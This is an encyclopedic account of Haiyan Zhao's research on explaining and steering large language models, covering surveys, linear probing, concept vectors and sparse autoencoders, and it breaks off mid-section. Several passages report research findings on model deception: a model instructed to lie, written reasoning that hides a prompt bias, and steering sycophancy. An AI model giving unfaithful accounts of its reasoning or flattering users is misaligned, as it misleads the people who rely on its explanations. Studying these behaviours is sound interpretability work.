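# Haiyan Zhao: career and research on explaining and steering large language models

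## Education, early work and doctoral study at NJIT

Haiyan Zhao is a doctoral researcher in computer science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), in Newark, who works on explaining and steering large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Zhao began working on the subject in 2023, at the start of a doctorate under Mengnan Du. Zhao had previously earned two engineering degrees in Wuhan, worked on some papers about making structures out of DNA, done freelance typesetting for a time and spent a year doing remote research for an Australian university.

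Several researchers are named Haiyan Zhao. dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists this one as *Haiyan Zhao 0003*, and the neighbouring entries belong to people at Peking University, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology and Nanchang Hangkong University. The entry begins in 2023, so the evidence for earlier years is Zhao's May 2024 CV and the papers themselves.

### Automation, DNA and a change of field

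On that CV, Zhao lists a bachelor's degree in automation from Wuhan University of Technology (2013–2017, ranked 9th of 229 students) and a master's in control engineering from Huazhong University of Science and Technology (2017–2019, ranked 10th of 111). Zhao won a National Scholarship from China's education ministry during each degree.

Zhao's master's supervisor, Xiaolong Shi, belonged to a school of automation but worked on DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a building material. DNA strands pair up by known rules, so a designer who picks the right sequences can mix a few strands and let them assemble into a chosen shape. Researchers usually heat the mixture to about 95 °C and cool it slowly, but the heat would ruin many of the drugs and proteins that such a structure might carry. In *Isothermal approach to assemble spatial DNA nanotubes for drug delivery*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2018)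 instead mixed two strands, each 42 bases long, with urea at 21 °C. Under the microscope they saw tubes between 100 and 800 nanometres long, which were still intact after more than a month. They saw none without urea. They did not load any drug into the tubes, so drug delivery remained a future goal.

Two more papers came out of these years. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *DNA origami frame filled with two types of single-stranded tiles*, addressed a problem with the same technique: short strands tend to curl into tubes and stay that way when the designer wants another shape. They folded one long strand into a rectangular frame and let two kinds of short strand fill it in, which also reduced the number of different strands they needed. The paper lists Zhao, the fourth of six authors, at Huazhong, more than two years after the master's ended. The other paper, a 2019 study in *Nature Biomedical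 Engineering* with Zhao as ninth author, concerned tiny particles that tumour cells shed and that doctors might load with cancer drugs. Physics World's *Tumour-derived soft microparticles can treat cancer* reported that the softer particles got deeper into the tumour and reached cells far from any blood vessel.

From September 2019 to the end of 2021, Zhao freelanced, designing templates for academic journals in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians and computer scientists use. The first computing research on the CV is a remote internship with Jianxin Li at Deakin University in Australia, from February 2022 to February 2023. Zhao worked on entity alignment, which means identifying records in two databases that refer to the same person, place or thing. The project was a model to do this by probabilistic logical reasoning while allowing for errors. The CV lists no paper from the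 project.

### Du's group and the ideas it works with

Zhao began the doctorate at NJIT in 2023, supervised by Du, who had earned his own at Texas A&M University under Xia Hu. Du leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Research Lab and is particularly interested in explaining language models. Zhao was the teaching assistant for Du's natural language processing course in 2023–2024. Their first major joint work, a survey of research on explaining language models, went online in September 2023. In October, Zhao gave three invited talks on the subject, at an NJIT seminar on financial technology, at UberAI and at a venue called MLLM-AI. In June 2024, Zhao spoke at the IEEE healthcare informatics conference about explaining training samples with language models.

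Explainability, also called interpretability, is the study of how to describe, in terms people understand, why a model produces its outputs. Language models are hard to explain because nobody writes the rules they follow. A model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, and training adjusts billions of settings in those layers until the predictions are good. An engineer can read every setting and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

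Much of Zhao's later work is about hidden representations. A hidden representation is the list of numbers a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer, often thousands of numbers long. To find out whether those numbers encode some property, such as whether a sentence is true, researchers train a simple classifier on them, called a linear probe. If the probe can sort sentences it has never met, the information is there. (Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter, and harder to settle.)

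One can also think of such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for a concept such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A simple way to get one, called difference-in-means, is to average the representations of examples that show the concept and subtract the average for examples that don't. Steering means adding a concept vector to the model's hidden representations while it runs, to change what it writes. Adding a good sycophancy vector should make the model flatter users more, and subtracting it should make the model flatter them less, with no retraining.

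Steering doesn't always work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares 24 families of concepts and finds that difference-in-means steering has a strong effect where the concept already lines up with the part of the model that picks the next word. Where the model represents the concept in a more tangled form, the vector points the wrong way and steering does little. No steering method works at a layer that doesn't yet represent the concept.

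One candidate tool for the tangled cases is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden representation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. Each entry in the list is called a latent. Since only a few latents are active for any given text, a person can often interpret one as a single feature, such as a topic or a tone. Zhao's papers from 2025 on use this tool heavily.

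### Two early joint papers

Zhao's first two joint papers at NJIT treat the model as a black box and use none of these tools. One changes the training labels, and the other changes the prompt. Zhao was a middle author on both.

**Soft labels against shortcuts.** The first addresses a problem Du had worked on for years. A model can score well on a test by learning accidental patterns in the data. For example, when a model is trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, most training pairs that share many words may be labelled "implies". The model can then learn to count shared words and ignore the meaning. Researchers call this a shortcut, and it fails on examples where the pattern doesn't hold.

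In *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, He, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce models' reliance on shortcuts by editing the training labels rather than the text. They first trained an ordinary "teacher" model and measured its confidence in each training example. They reasoned that extreme confidence, above roughly 90%, usually means the example contains a shortcut. For every such example, they moved part of the label into an added dummy category. If the teacher was 99% confident, about 0.44 of the label went to the dummy category and 0.56 stayed on the right answer. A second "student" model trained on the ordinary labels for two passes over the data, then on the softened ones. The dummy category was removed at test time. Softening the labels reduces the student's reward for certainty on the easy examples, which encourages it to learn from other features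 of the text.

They tested this mainly on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with two tasks: the sentence-implication task, from a dataset called MNLI, and checking claims against evidence, from one called FEVER. Each has companion test sets on which the usual shortcuts fail. Accuracy, in per cent:

| Test set | Ordinary training | Soft label encoding |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard test | 84.5 | 81.2 |
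| HANS (shortcuts fail) | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| FEVER, standard test | 85.6 | 87.5 |
| FEVER symmetric 1 (shortcuts fail) | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| FEVER symmetric 2 (shortcuts fail) | 62.2 | 66.9 |

The method raised accuracy on the hard sets by about five points each. On the standard MNLI test it lowered accuracy by more than three points, a bigger drop than the paper's phrase "satisfactory in-distribution accuracy" suggests. Averaged over the FEVER tests, soft label encoding beat the best rival method by half a point, but that lead doesn't mean much because the two symmetric sets hold only about 700 pairs each. Averaged over the MNLI tests, it came behind three of its four competitors. A good part of the gain also came from the training schedule, since the improvement on the first symmetric set was half as large without the two initial passes on ordinary labels. He and colleagues got similar results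 on FEVER with a second model, RoBERTa, and acknowledged that teacher confidence is only one of many ways to measure a shortcut. The paper appeared at the LREC-COLING conference in 2024. The method is attractive because it saves researchers the work of identifying the shortcuts in advance.

The second paper, *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, January 2024), had bolder results than the first, but they have held up less well. It examined whether the number of steps in chain-of-thought prompting matters in itself. This technique gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, either by asking it to think step by step or by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

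They had GPT-4 rewrite the worked examples to add steps that, in their view, brought no new information: restating the question, focusing on the key words, summing up the problem so far, checking the answer, and writing out an equation. For prompts with no worked examples, they told the model "you must think more steps". Most of the tests used GPT-3.5 on eight sets of problems in arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation.

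On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 78.8% when they lengthened examples the model had written for itself, and from 64.1% to 76.1% with only an instruction to think more. Merging steps lowered accuracy to about that of a prompt with no examples. Planting one error in each worked example made little difference on arithmetic. From this they drew the claim people remember, that the length of the chain matters more than whether it is correct.

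The evidence is weaker than the claim. Jin and colleagues wrote that accuracy improved on all the datasets, but in their own results some scores fell with longer examples, from 73.5% to 71.2% on joining the last letters of words and from 92.1% to 89.0% on one arithmetic set with human-written examples. The instruction to think more left three of the eight scores unchanged. The headline figures also use whichever number of steps worked best for each dataset, which makes the method look better. The error test was mild. In the printed arithmetic example, one line reads 10 + 8 = 48 but the next gives the correct sum, so the reasoning is still sound apart from one slip. On logic puzzles about flipped coins, a single error often did derail the whole chain. It's also hard to accept that writing an equation or checking an answer adds only length.

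Later research has mostly looked instead at the length of the reasoning that models produce themselves. Newer models reason at great length without any worked examples. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined controlled experiments with theory and described the result as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the number of steps, peaks and then falls. The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), which cites that study, found the same rise and fall when it held the question fixed. By January 2026, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) described the curve as a consistent finding.

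Hard questions may lead to both longer answers and more errors, which would make length seem harmful when difficulty is the cause. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controls for this by comparing several attempts at the same question. On mathematics tests, picking the shortest attempt scored 2.2 to 15.7 points higher than picking one at random, and as much as 34.5 points higher than picking the longest. The effect depends on the task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic however long they reasoned, and longer reasoning reduced accuracy only on some problems designed to expose this failure.

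These results don't refute the 2024 experiment, which tested worked examples in prompts for an older model and reported gains only up to about six added steps, but they do make it a poor guide to how much a model should think. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?: In-Distribution Evidence that Content, Not Length, Matters* (2026) also directly disputes the idea that length itself helps. Jin and colleagues acknowledged the main gap in their work, that they had not looked inside the models to see why extra steps helped, and proposed to do that next.

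### Collaborators and current position

In most later papers, Zhao studies the internal workings of language models with a fairly stable group of co-authors. Du co-wrote every computer-science paper that Zhao lists. Zirui He, who led the soft-label paper while at the Stevens Institute of Technology, later joined Du's group at NJIT as a doctoral student in data science and worked with Zhao again on a sparse-autoencoder method for making models follow instructions. Ninghao Liu, who was at the University of Georgia when the soft-label paper came out, also co-wrote the 2023 survey.

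Among the other co-authors listed in dblp, Fan Yang appears most often, from the 2023 survey through to the steering papers. Xuansheng Wu first appears on *Usable XAI*, a 2024 survey on putting explanations to practical use, and later on the sparse-autoencoder work, often with Liu. Ali Payani and Bo Shen co-wrote the paper on concept vectors that Zhao published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Himabindu Lakkaraju appears once, on a 2024 essay about two ways of interpreting language models, and Shen joined as a co-author on the version that *SIGKDD Explorations* published in 2025.

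Du has since left NJIT. A mirror of his home page, stored in June 2026, lists him as an assistant professor in the School of Artificial Intelligence at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He does not say when he moved, and the last NJIT honour in his list of news is from May 2024.

Zhao seems to have stayed at NJIT. On a personal page archived in the same month, Zhao reports being a third-year graduate student there and "working closely" with Du. That fits a start in 2023 and the 2025–2026 academic year, and the page is recent enough to include a paper accepted for a 2026 conference. Zhao mentions no thesis defence or new post there, and neither Zhao nor Du explains how supervision works while they are at different universities. Zhao's position is confirmed only as of the first half of 2026; a student who began in 2023 would normally be in the fourth year by that autumn.

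## Survey papers on explaining language models

Between 2023 and 2025, Zhao co-wrote five surveys of research on explaining AI models. Zhao is first author of two, joint first author of two more and second author of the fifth.

### The 2023 survey

The best-known survey is *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Zhao is the first of nine authors and Du is the last. *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published the 38-page paper in 2024.

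Zhao and colleagues sorted explanation methods by how people adapt the model to a task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, engineers take a model already trained on raw text and train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. BERT is the usual example. In the prompting paradigm, the user describes the task in the prompt. Prompted models are either base models, which are trained only to continue text, or assistant models such as GPT-4, which are also trained to follow instructions.

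They gave three reasons for treating prompted models separately. Many older methods need too much computation to run on models with billions of parameters. Explaining a single prediction is less informative when the model reasons its way to an answer. And a common method, fitting a simple model to imitate the complicated one, can't capture that reasoning.

For fine-tuned models, they divided the methods again into local and global ones. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model called a particular review positive. Researchers can score each input word, examine the model's attention weights (which set how much each word draws on the others), compare the input with other examples, or train a model to write an explanation in words. A global explanation covers what the model has learned in general. The global methods are linear probes, the study of single neurons, tests for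 chosen concepts, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm that a group of connected neurons carries out.

Two of the local methods can disagree about the same sentence. For example, a model might give the review "The film was not bad" a 0.70 chance of being positive (the numbers here are invented). The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time and measures how much the chance falls. Without "not" it falls to 0.10, so "not" scores 0.60. Without "bad" it falls to 0.40, so "bad" scores 0.30 and counts as evidence that the review is positive. Leave-one-out treats the words as independent, but the effect of "bad" here depends on "not".

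SHAP, a method borrowed from game theory, instead adds the words in every possible order and averages the effect of each. In a simplified example, "The film was" stays fixed and scores 0.50 alone. Adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.10, and adding it after "bad" raises it by 0.60, for an average of +0.25. Adding "bad" first lowers the score by 0.40, and adding it after "not" raises it by 0.30, for an average of −0.05. These averages are more sensible, and they add up to 0.20, the difference between the scores of the full sentence and its first three words.

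SHAP can require a lot of computation. The number of word combinations doubles with every added word and passes a million at 20 words, so in practice people approximate. It's also unclear what "removing" a word should mean, since one can replace it with a blank, an average or a random substitute. *From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024), a survey that appeared about four months later, cited Zhao and colleagues for the point that SHAP becomes less practical on large models.

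The survey also covers a long debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In several studies, the weights failed to identify the words that mattered most to the prediction. Other researchers replied that some of those tests were biased and that attention in BERT encodes grammar. Zhao and colleagues didn't expect the debate to end soon, because the field has no agreed way to evaluate an explanation.

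They proposed that an evaluation should measure whether an explanation is plausible, meaning it makes sense to people, and whether it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model actually did. To test plausibility, researchers compare the words a method highlights with the words human annotators marked. To test faithfulness, they delete the highlighted words and measure how far the model's confidence drops (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency).

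These measures also have problems. In the example above, "not" alone would have a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and "not bad" only 0.20, though most people would give "not bad" as the reason. Zhao and colleagues report that the measures often contradict one another, so the best explanation by one measure can be the worst by another.

For prompted models, the main thing to evaluate is the reasoning the model writes out, and the evidence the survey gathered on this was discouraging. In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". This influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their explanations didn't mention it. Another study found that larger models tended to give less faithful reasoning than smaller ones. In a third, people who read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often guessed wrongly how the model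 would answer related questions, so even a plausible explanation can mislead readers about the model.

The survey closes with seven open problems. The most basic is that nobody knows the true explanation of a model's output, so proposed explanations can't be checked against it. Two others are which features of the design or training data produce new skills in large models, and why fine-tuned and prompted models behave so differently on unfamiliar data. Both kinds of model also take shortcuts and contain many parts that engineers could remove with little loss. Researchers mostly study finished models and so miss what happens during training. The last problem is safety, and Zhao and colleagues wanted audits to include explanations. They note weaknesses in nearly every method but rarely recommend one over another, so the survey is more useful for learning what methods exist than for choosing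 among them.

### Two views of a model's insides

In February 2024 Zhao was first of four authors, with Lakkaraju third, on a shorter and more opinionated paper, *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued that scoring input words does little to make models honest or fair and that researchers need to look inside the models, and they described two ways to do so.

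The bottom-up view, mechanistic interpretability, starts from neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between words) and looks for circuits, small groups of them that together do one job. The standard example is the induction head. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, one head finds what followed "Marie" last time and a second head raises the odds of "Curie". This work can show what specific parts of a model do. In one study the paper reviews, researchers told a model to lie and traced the lying to heads in five layers by replacing the activity of selected heads with activity from honest runs.

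Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more features to represent than neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these features.

Representation engineering is the top-down approach. Researchers start from a behaviour such as dishonesty, rather than from the model's individual parts, and look for its trace in the hidden representations. For example, when researchers plotted a model's representations of true and false statements, the two groups separated along a straight line, and they could use that direction to steer the model. Researchers can therefore detect and change a behaviour without explaining how the model produces it. However, each classifier detects only the behaviour it was trained to detect.

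Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that neither view had achieved much. Much of the theory of circuits came from toy models with one or two layers and no feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters in a real model. They estimated that researchers could explain well under a third of a model's parameters. Networks trained on the same simple arithmetic can also learn different circuits. Both views had helped researchers locate biases, but neither explained where the biases came from.

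The two views differ mostly in their starting point, and they overlap more than the paper suggests. The lying study counts as bottom-up, but the researchers found the heads with linear probes, the main tool of the top-down view.

On 15 April 2024 Zhao and colleagues replaced the paper with a revision titled *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, and Bo Shen joined as third author. The first version was about how to align models with human values, while the revision covers how models' parts store knowledge, what their hidden representations encode, and how they learn to generalise during training. Alignment became one of three applications, alongside editing facts in a model and pruning it to save computing power. Zhao and colleagues called progress on all three relatively modest. They moved the comparison of the two views to an appendix.

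The revision corrected a wrong citation for an important sparse-autoencoder study but introduced a mistake about the method. It describes the features as "predefined", but a sparse autoencoder learns them from data. The first version was correct on this point. The features were known in advance only in one artificial test, which researchers set up to see whether the method could recover them.

*SIGKDD Explorations* published the paper in December 2025, nearly two years after the first version. The published version, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Models Work* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has a third title, which replaces "Explainability Perspective" with "Interpretability Perspective". It also adds a sixth author, Ali Payani, whom Zhao's own publication list leaves out.

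### Putting explanations to use

*Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, March 2024) starts by arguing that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) tend to stop once they have an explanation and a picture of it, and neglect "the last mile" of using it. Zhao is second of eleven authors and one of four who contributed equally as first authors. The paper later went to *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data*.

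The paper describes two obstacles to making explanations useful. Someone has to inspect them, which takes up labour that AI is meant to save. Researchers also build explanation methods as mathematical tools, so the results often mean little to the people who need them. The paper sets out ten strategies. Seven use explanations to improve models, and three use language models to improve explanations.

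One of the seven is to diagnose a model by scoring the words of its prompt. This is harder for a chatbot than for a review classifier, because a classifier picks from a few labels, while a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways. A workable approach treats each word of the answer as a separate prediction, scores every prompt word against every answer word, and combines the scores. Wu and colleagues compared how much computation different scoring methods need. For a 100-word prompt and a 50-word answer, masking each prompt word in turn takes about 100 runs of the model. A method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, takes one forward pass and about 50 backward passes. Exact SHAP would take about 2¹⁰⁰ runs, which is infeasible.

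Another strategy traces an output to the training examples that most influenced it, so that engineers can debug the data as well as the model. Until recently, this took too much computation for large models. The 2023 survey describes how Anthropic used an approximation to do it for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages matched the reasoning the question required, while in smaller ones they were often unrelated to the question in meaning.

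The three strategies that work in the other direction use language models as assistants. A model can turn a table of word scores into plain sentences, help to design systems that are easier to interpret, or stand in for the people who would otherwise label data and judge explanations. This addresses the cost of human labour, but it is also risky. It follows from the 2023 survey that fluent sentences make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful, and people may not notice this if a second model grades the explanation.

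*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025), which proposes a framework for explaining language models, draws on the ten strategies to argue that explanations should help with debugging, safety monitoring and user trust.

### Sparse autoencoders and vision-language models

The last two surveys cover narrower subjects, and both appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, in 2025.

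*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool that the Lakkaraju paper had introduced as a promising way to undo superposition. Zhao is third of seven authors and one of three joint first authors. The survey explains the principles of sparse autoencoders, their architectures (including the different ways to force most of the latents to zero) and their applications, which are explaining what a model computes, steering it, and making the training of future models more transparent. Shu, Wu and colleagues judged the tool valuable despite the remaining difficulties of implementation and scaling.

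Expectations of sparse autoencoders have risen since then. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) is a critical survey that treats recoverability, interpretability and utility separately. These headings are more useful to anyone deciding whether to use the tool, because a latent can be easy to interpret and still be useless for a given task. The survey cites SAIF, the instruction-following method on which Zhao and He were joint first authors.

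The other survey, *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers models that take both pictures and text. Zhao is second of six authors. "Alignment" here means agreement between the picture and the words, not agreement with human values. The survey sorts visible failures into errors about objects (describing a dog that isn't in the photo), attributes (calling a red car blue) and relations (saying a cup is under the table when it is on it). It separates these failures from mismatches in the model's internal representations.

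Shu and colleagues placed the causes of misalignment at three levels: the training data, the model's design and the moment it produces an answer. If a model wrongly describes a car as blue, the error might come from careless captions, a component that handles colour poorly, or a tendency to write "blue" in similar sentences, and each cause would need a different fix. Earlier surveys had often classed such errors as hallucination. Shu and colleagues treat hallucination as only one possible result of misalignment, and review the existing remedies along with their assumptions and trade-offs.

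### How the 2023 classification has aged

The top-level division of the 2023 survey, between fine-tuned and prompted models, has dated most. Even at the time, it separated related methods by putting linear probes under fine-tuned models and representation engineering, which relies on linear probes, under prompted ones. Zhao's own later surveys don't use the division, and neither do several recent overviews by others. *Explain AI Models*, a 2025 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, groups explanations by whether they trace the output back to the input, the training data or the model's components. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has four categories: behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) arranges methods by stages in a language model's workflow.

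The 2023 scheme fits reasoning models poorly. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, but Zhao and colleagues discussed chain of thought mainly as something a user elicits with a prompt. Adebayo (2025), in *Technical Deep Dive 2*, a session of the NeurIPS tutorial, put reasoning models in a separate category, alongside "self-explanatory" models and models that are interpretable by design. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, looked for the source of reasoning inside the network and proposed that it lies mainly in the component of the attention layers that combines the output of the heads. That is a global, mechanistic explanation, a type the survey lists under fine-tuned models like BERT.

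The distinction between local and global explanations is still useful, but newer methods combine the two. The introductory guide *Understanding LLMs* describes attribution graphs. To build one, researchers replace a model's hard-to-read layers with more readable substitutes and trace which internal features led to a particular output. The graph is local because it explains one output, but it uses the kind of circuit-tracing that the survey classed as global.

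The 2023 survey gave mechanistic interpretability one subsection, but in 2025 ICML's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* presented it as a sub-field of its own. The survey also has no category for models designed to be understandable from the start, which are the subject of a later survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve "interpretability" for models that people can understand directly, and "explainability" for methods applied to models that they can't.

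Word-scoring methods have lasted better than the 2023 survey predicted. In a master's thesis at the University of Hull, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) altered the words of a prompt, measured how much the answers changed, and fitted a simple imitation of the model to estimate how much each word mattered. The 2023 survey described this approach as too crude for prompted models, and *Usable XAI* called it impractical. Dehghani applied it to GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5, in some tests with only 30 altered prompts. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it can be used on commercial models that outsiders can only query. It shows which words in the prompt mattered but not how the model got from them to its answer, so it doesn't resolve the survey's doubt about reasoning.

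The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations has aged best. A reasoning model produces pages of text that look like an account of its thinking, but the experiments from 2023 are a good reason not to assume that the account is faithful.

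## Probing for concepts and modelling them as distributions

In 2024 Zhao worked on three papers that rely on linear probes. Others led two of them, one on the layers where concepts become readable and one on languages other than English. Zhao led the third, which addresses the problem that probes trained on different examples of the same concept produce different concept vectors.

### Concept depth

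In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that models work out simple concepts in their early layers and harder ones in deeper layers. The paper, on which Zhao is seventh of thirteen authors, appeared at the COLING conference in 2025.

They took nine open models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and nine sets of two-way questions. Three sets cover facts, four cover emotion and tone, and two need reasoning. At every layer they trained a probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. These are some of the results for Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers (accuracy in per cent):

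| Depth | City locations | Film reviews | Multi-step trivia | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 59.0 | 73.0 | 51.9 | 69.0 |
| 25% | 95.0 | 90.0 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 93.2 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| 67% | 100.0 | 92.2 | 73.3 | 88.0 |
| 83% | 98.0 | 92.5 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Last layer | 95.0 | 93.8 | 60.4 | 57.0 |

Probes for city locations and film reviews did well a quarter of the way through the model, while accuracy on the reasoning tasks peaked around two-thirds of the way through and then declined. Larger models generally reached higher peaks and levelled off earlier. In Gemma-2B, putting random letters before the question or compressing the weights to 8 bits delayed the rise in accuracy, but compressing them to 16 bits made little difference.

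The general pattern is believable, but the argument for it is partly circular. Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy if probes did well on it in early or middle layers, so the concepts in easy datasets were bound to appear in shallow layers. They also measured difficulty independently, by prompting three chat models with the same questions, and reported that the two measures agreed. Yet the chat models did worse on two datasets the paper calls easy, sarcasm (66%) and common knowledge (65%), than on two it calls complex, the trivia (70%) and a set of altered facts (71%).

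The common-knowledge result is also misleading. The probe on Gemma-7B's first layer was 74% accurate, and Jin and colleagues concluded that models understand this task in shallow layers. But the probe reached that accuracy by giving the more common answer almost every time. Its F1 score, which depends on how many positive cases a probe finds and how often its positive predictions are right, was only 0.05 out of 1.

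A successful probe shows that some weighted sum of a layer's numbers separates the two kinds of example, but not that the model uses that sum. The coin-flip probe was 88% accurate two-thirds of the way through Gemma-7B but close to chance at the last layer, which is used to predict the next word. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

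### Probing in sixteen languages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing in 16 languages on three Qwen and two Gemma models. They used 1,496 true or false statements about cities and 1,000 hotel reviews, and translated both from English into the other languages with Google Translate. They classed seven languages as high-resource, meaning that plenty of digital text exists in them, and nine as low-resource. Zhao is second of four authors on the current version and fourth of five in an earlier list on dblp.

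On the city statements, probes on Qwen-7B scored 99% in English and 98% in French and German, but 44% in Burmese and 39% in Tamil. The two groups sometimes overlapped, as on Gemma-7B, where probes scored higher in Burmese (81%) than in Chinese (76%).

Some scores are suspiciously low. A probe that guesses should get about half of a two-way test right, but the one for Burmese on the smallest Qwen model got 33%, which is too low to be chance on roughly 300 test statements. This can happen when a dataset contains a true and a false statement about the same city, because a probe that memorises the city's name from one statement will get the other wrong. Li and colleagues don't explain the scores below 50%, but they acknowledge that machine translation may have added noise. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model's poor grasp of Tamil from poor translation into Tamil.

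They also compared the probes' vectors across languages. For Qwen-1.8B on the hotel reviews, the German and French vectors had similarities to the English vector above 0.6 at most layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For low-resource languages, the similarity mostly stayed below 0.3. That is weak evidence that the model represents sentiment differently in those languages, because a probe that has learned little produces a mostly random vector, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly unrelated. To interpret such comparisons, one needs to know how much two vectors for the same concept in the same language differ.

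### Why one concept yields many vectors

Haiyan Zhao, Heng Zhao of Wake Forest University, and colleagues addressed this variation in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024). The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

A linear probe turns a hidden representation *h* into a probability *p* that the text shows the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *w·h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Training picks the weights that minimise

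−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)|w|²

where *n* is the number of examples and *yᵢ* is 1 if example *i* shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and the second, whose strength is λ, keeps the weights small. Rescaled to length 1, *w* is the concept vector.

Setting the derivative to zero shows where the variation comes from:

w = (1/λn) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

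The vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, with the most weight on those that are hardest for the probe to classify, so different examples give a different vector. Zhao and colleagues trained each probe on 2,000 examples, but a representation in Gemma-7B has 3,072 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, there are almost always infinitely many directions that separate the training set perfectly, and the penalty selects one that depends on the sample.

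### Fitting a Gaussian to the vectors

Their method, the Gaussian concept subspace (GCS), replaces the single vector with a distribution of vectors. For each concept it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 5,000 short texts about the concept and 5,000 that are not about it.
2. The researchers draw 1,000 of each at random, run them through the model and train a probe on the representation of each text's last token, usually at the second-to-last layer.
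3. They repeat the draw 1,000 times, which gives 1,000 "observed" vectors.
4. They compute the mean and variance of each coordinate across those vectors. These define a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions.
5. They draw 1,000 new "sampled" vectors from the part of the distribution within one standard deviation of the mean.

The fit assumes that the vectors follow a bell curve and that their coordinates vary independently. Zhao and colleagues assumed independence for simplicity, and the assumption would be hard to avoid. In Gemma-7B, fully describing how the coordinates vary together would take about 4.7 million numbers, far too many to estimate from 1,000 vectors.

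Suppose, in a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, that two probes give the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a similarity of 0.96. The mean is (0.7, 0.7), and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1. A new vector within one standard deviation can have any values between 0.6 and 0.8, such as (0.65, 0.75). The mean has a similarity of 0.99 to both originals, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. But (0.8, 0.8) is also allowed, because the independence assumption discards the pattern in the originals, where one coordinate is high only when the other is low. The assumption also makes "subspace" a loose term, because a distribution that varies in every coordinate fills the whole space.

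### Do the sampled vectors represent the concept?

Zhao and colleagues tested GCS on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, with 16 concepts in four categories: sports events, populated places, animals and film genres.

They first found similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 among observed vectors, above 0.93 among sampled vectors, and typically 0.88 to 0.93 between the two sets. They took this as evidence that the sampled vectors are faithful to the concept, but the method guarantees numbers like these for any concept. If the observed vectors have an average similarity of 0.85, drawing each coordinate from a bell curve cut off at one standard deviation gives sampled vectors with a similarity of about 0.95 to one another and 0.90 to the observed ones.

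Accuracy is a better test. Sampled vectors classified texts about as well as the observed ones and sometimes better, especially the sampled vectors nearest the mean. However, the comparison favours the sampled vectors. Each observed vector was tested on texts that its own probe was not trained on, while the sampled vectors were tested on all 10,000 texts, including those used to train the probes from which the distribution was estimated.

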